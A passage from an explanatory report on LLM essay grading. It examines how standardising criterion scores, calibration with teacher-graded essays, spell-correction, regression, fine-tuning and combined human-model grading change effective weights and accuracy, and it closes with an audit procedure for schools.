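| Total from standardised scores | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.80 | −0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.25 |
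| Final grade | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The last row converts the totals back to the teachers' scale. If the teachers' grades for the reference essays have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and the standardised totals have a standard deviation of 0.89, the grade is 3.5 + 1.2 × total / 0.89.

With raw scores, plot has an effective weight of only 48%, and the rowing-boat story wins. Standardising raises plot to 75% and puts the lighthouse story ahead. Plot ends up above its stated 70% because standardising only fixes how much one standard deviation of each criterion adds to the total. A criterion's share of the variance also depends on the correlation between the criteria, and the criterion with the larger stated weight tends to get a share larger than that weight. If the school wants exactly 70%, it can multiply the standardised scores by 0.655 for plot and 0.345 for the other criterion,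 and the lighthouse story still wins.

The rowing-boat story still gets an above-average grade, although its plot contradicts itself three times, because the model gave it the same 4 for plot as most other essays. Changing the weights can't correct this, because no weighting can separate plots that have the same score. The lighthouse story could also easily lose its lead. If the model gave its plot a 4 on another run, its grade would fall from 4.6 to 2.2. A school that standardises tightly bunched scores should therefore average several runs first.

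The reference means and standard deviations should also stay fixed, since otherwise a pupil's grade would depend on who else is in the class. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, tested a related adjustment on four small models. They had each model score every criterion in a separate request, then averaged the scores and stretched the averages to fill the official scale. One of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, had given nearly all its criterion scores between 2 and 4 out of 10. Stretching raised its kappa from 0.204 to 0.388, and most of the gain remained when the researchers took the limits for stretching from 30 other essays and kept them fixed. Kappa fell slightly for SmolLM2, which already used a wide range. But the researchers stretched the average rather than the separate criteria, so they corrected severity and spread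 without changing the weights.

### Correcting the language before scoring the content

If misspellings lower a model's content scores, the school can correct them before the model scores the content. The model scores spelling on the original essay and plot or argument on a corrected copy, and the school adds up the scores. This reduces the effect of misspellings on the content score, including any halo effect, but doesn't change the weight the school gives to the spelling score.

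The correction can change the meaning, as GPT-4 Turbo may have done with "outer collectives" in the essay about the shoe shop. The lighthouse story ends with "he wuld have dyed", and a simple spelling checker would leave "dyed" alone because it is a real word. A language model would probably write "died", but it might also improve things it should leave alone. In the rowing-boat story, changing "the last boat" to "a boat" would remove the first contradiction, and the pupil would get credit for the model's repair.

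A school can limit this risk by letting the software replace only single words and having it list every change. A teacher or the pupil can then check any change that isn't an obvious respelling. If the intended word is unclear, it is better to leave the original.

No one seems to have published a test of whether this procedure makes LLMs' content scores for school essays more accurate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade corrected TOEFL essays, and the scores rose, but their rubric rewards accurate language, so the rise doesn't show that GPT-4 judged content better.

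### Calibrating on essays that teachers have graded

Calibration adjusts a model's scores using essays that people have already graded. The simplest version corrects only for severity. The school calculates the average difference between the model's scores and the teachers', then subtracts it from every later score the model gives.

Sunkavalli tested this with the twelve models that had graded the Brazilian ENEM essays. Each trial used up to 100 human-scored essays to adjust a model and 400 others to measure its remaining error. The table gives the average root mean square error over 200 random draws, a measure that gives large errors more weight.

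| Adjustment, using 100 human-scored essays | Error on the 1000-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average gap | 160 |
| Match the human mean and spread | 154 |
| Match the whole human distribution | 178 |

Subtracting the average gap already reduced the error to 167 with ten essays, so most of the benefit came from a simple correction based on little data. The effect at a pass mark of 600 was much larger. Judged by the human reference scores, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before calibration. After calibration with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10%, but it also wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of the pupils would still have got the wrong result, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of these models should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted. The reference scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so some of the remaining error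 may come from those scores.

Subtracting an average gap can't change a criterion's weight. If the school subtracts b from every total T, then

Cov(x_k, T − b) = Cov(x_k, T) and Var(T − b) = Var(T)

so the effective weight, w_k Cov(x_k, T) / Var(T), stays the same. Stretching the totals by a factor c doesn't help either, because c² appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Even matching the whole distribution never moves one essay past another. In the invented class where the model graded only spelling, its average was the same as the teacher's, so the school would subtract zero and Jonas would still lose three points.

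The same applies to corrections for single criteria. Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting average gaps before using a model's scores. They found that a very small sample of essays is often enough to detect harshness on grammar and conventions, but that content criteria usually require far more.

Calibration does change the weights if it adds something new to the formula. Rangel and Davalos combined the average score of their three best models with essay length, and used human-scored essays to learn how much each should count. With 100 such essays, kappa rose from 0.621 without length to 0.758 with it, slightly above the 0.745 for human raters. In one of their fits, the formula was

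−6.91 + 0.57 × model average + 1.39 × natural logarithm of the word count

A 610-word essay that all three models gave a 3 came out at 3.68, which counted as a 4. A 305-word essay with the same model scores would come out at about 2.7 and get a 3. So some of the extra agreement with human raters comes from copying their preference for long essays. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the decision matters.

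### Letting a model read and a regression weigh

A deeper change is to stop asking the model for a grade. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, Cole Walsh and Rodica Ivan describe a system in which GPT-5 models only check an answer for particular content, and a regression then combines the results into a score. This limits both the system's sensitivity to spelling and the weight spelling gets in the score, because the regression has no spelling feature.

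The assessment has 30 questions about how students would handle difficult situations. In one, two friends leading a group project disagree over a strict schedule. A good answer suggests ways to manage the disagreement, and the model checks for such behaviour. Walsh and Ivan built the system with 26,571 answers from 910 students, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 5. They report that it performed about as well as the raters.

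For the test, the researchers selected 545 answers, averaging 54 words. They used software to imitate spelling errors by replacing, deleting or inserting random characters. They also had GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex language, and they paired answers with the wrong questions.

| Version of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 |
| 10% of characters corrupted | 3.21 |
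| 20% | 3.08 |
| 30% | 2.98 |
| 35% | 2.80 |
| 40% | 2.24 |
| 50% | 1.70 |
| Simplest language | 2.89 |
| Most complex language | 3.22 |
| Paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Scores hardly moved until about 30% of the characters were corrupted, a level at which a person can barely read the text. Random errors are harder to decipher than most pupils' misspellings. Off-topic answers lost up to 1.42 points, so the system wasn't giving every answer a similar score.

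Vocabulary and sentence structure had a small effect. Walsh and Ivan emphasise that scores barely differed between versions up to six school grades apart in reading difficulty. The difference across the full range of ten grades was 0.33 points. The simplest versions were also shorter than the most complex ones (42 words compared with 49), so they may have lost some content.

These are the best results for any remedy here, but the two researchers built the system and work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the assessment. They tested one system on short answers in which spelling was meant to be irrelevant, and 80% of the students were native speakers of English or had equivalent skills. The averages could also hide rises and falls in individual students' scores. The researchers did not compare the system with the same GPT-5 models grading directly, so it is unclear how much of the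 robustness came from the regression and how much from the models' ability to read badly misspelled text.

For a story, the model would need features such as "every event has a cause" or "no character is in two places at once". Checking these across several pages is probably harder than finding a helpful suggestion in 54 words, and if the model can't detect the features reliably, the regression will give them little weight.

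The regression can also learn unwanted preferences from the human scores, though only through the features it receives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used a model to score seven qualities of each essay and human ratings to estimate how much each quality should count. Raters harshly penalised essays they thought were very likely written by AI, so the 22 ratings affected by this suspicion were removed before the estimation.

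### Fine-tuning on human scores

Fine-tuning trains the model itself on scored essays, which can change severity, sensitivity, halo and weight all at once. The developer doesn't choose the new weights, because the model learns whatever best reproduces the raters' scores.

Gayed used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Each of the 480 training examples contained the rubric, the essay and a single overall score, with no explanation of how the rater had weighed the criteria. In an earlier test, the same type of model, trained on 120 essays, reached a kappa of 0.828 on 360 new ones. The gaps between first-language groups appeared in the version trained on all 480.

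More training doesn't always help. *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026) reports that adding LoRA fine-tuning slightly lowered accuracy on TOEFL and ELLIPSE essays, both with 32 scored essays and with the full training sets. Better results appear in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which tested Perplexity's Decider, a model fine-tuned to choose among fixed answers. In one mode, Decider gave exactly the human score on 51.0% of the ELLIPSE criteria, about as often as a human rater matched the other raters (51.4%). The three general models matched the human score on between 14% and 30%. The researchers can't explain Decider's result, and matching human scores on each criterion doesn't show how a model would weigh the criteria.

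Fine-tuning could help more if the parts of the argument were marked in the training essays. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) compared scorers trained on essays marked this way with scorers trained on plain essays. In ten trials, every scorer trained with the markings was more accurate than every scorer trained without them. A scorer that identifies claims and evidence more reliably may rely less on spelling as a substitute, but the study didn't measure this.

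The main danger is that the model also learns the raters' halo effect. Baumartz and colleagues cite work by Amorim and colleagues in which older scoring systems performed better after the researchers removed rater bias from the training data. For spelling, a developer could have teachers score the content of corrected copies, then train the model to predict those scores from the misspelled originals. The teachers couldn't penalise misspellings they never saw, and the model would learn that misspellings don't lower the content score. This method still needs testing, and any mistakes in the corrected copies would carry over into the training scores.

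### Combining a teacher's score with a model's

A school can also have both a teacher and a model grade each essay. Karjus and colleagues discuss this for the Estonian exams, with a human moderator for large disagreements. Averaging the two grades reduces a weighting error but doesn't remove it. If a teacher takes off 0.2 points for certain misspellings and the model takes off 0.6, the average takes off 0.4. The moderator matters more for pupils like Jonas, whose two grades are three points apart. But the school still has to pay a teacher to read every essay, and the moderator won't see cases where both graders make the same mistake.

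### An audit that a school could run

Corsi and colleagues found that agreement between models and staff depended on the model, the prompt and the university, so a school can't rely on an audit from somewhere else. A small one of its own would take three teachers about a day or two:

1. Choose 42 recent essays, including some with good ideas and poor spelling and some with the opposite. Do this before looking at any model grades.
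2. Make two more versions of each essay. In one, correct only the spelling. In the other, leave the spelling alone and damage the content, for example by removing the evidence for the main claim or making two events contradict each other. Have a colleague check every edit.
3. Give all 126 texts to the model three times, each in a new conversation, with the prompt that the school uses for real grades. Ask for criterion scores and an overall score, and average the three runs.
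4. Have each teacher grade 42 texts with the same rubric, 14 of each version. No teacher should see two versions of the same essay or any of the model's scores.
5. Compare how much each edit changes the model's scores and the teachers' scores, on each criterion and overall.

An audit this small can only find large faults. If the change in the model's grade has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across essays, the 95% margin of error for the average change is about a quarter of a point. The teachers' margin will be wider because different teachers grade the different versions. With a few hundred essays, the school could also estimate the weights by regression, as *Autorubric* did for teaching assistants' marks.

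The pattern of changes suggests which remedy to try:

| What the audit finds | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model's grades are too low or too high by a similar amount throughout | Severity | Subtract the average gap |
| The model's content score rises when only the spelling improves | Sensitivity or halo | Score content separately, on a corrected copy |
| Its content score falls for damaged content, but its overall score barely does | Weight | Compute the total from standardised criterion scores |
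| Its content score doesn't fall for damaged content, but the teachers' does | The model misses the flaw | Have teachers score content |

The school should repeat the comparison on different essays after applying a remedy, and again whenever the provider changes the model. A small check is often enough to detect a change in how harshly the model grades. Sunkavalli could detect four of five version changes at least 86% of the time by having the old and new versions grade the same 20 essays. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points out of 1000, required about 100 essays. But a new version can give spelling more weight without changing the average grade, so the school should include some of the edited pairs in the check.
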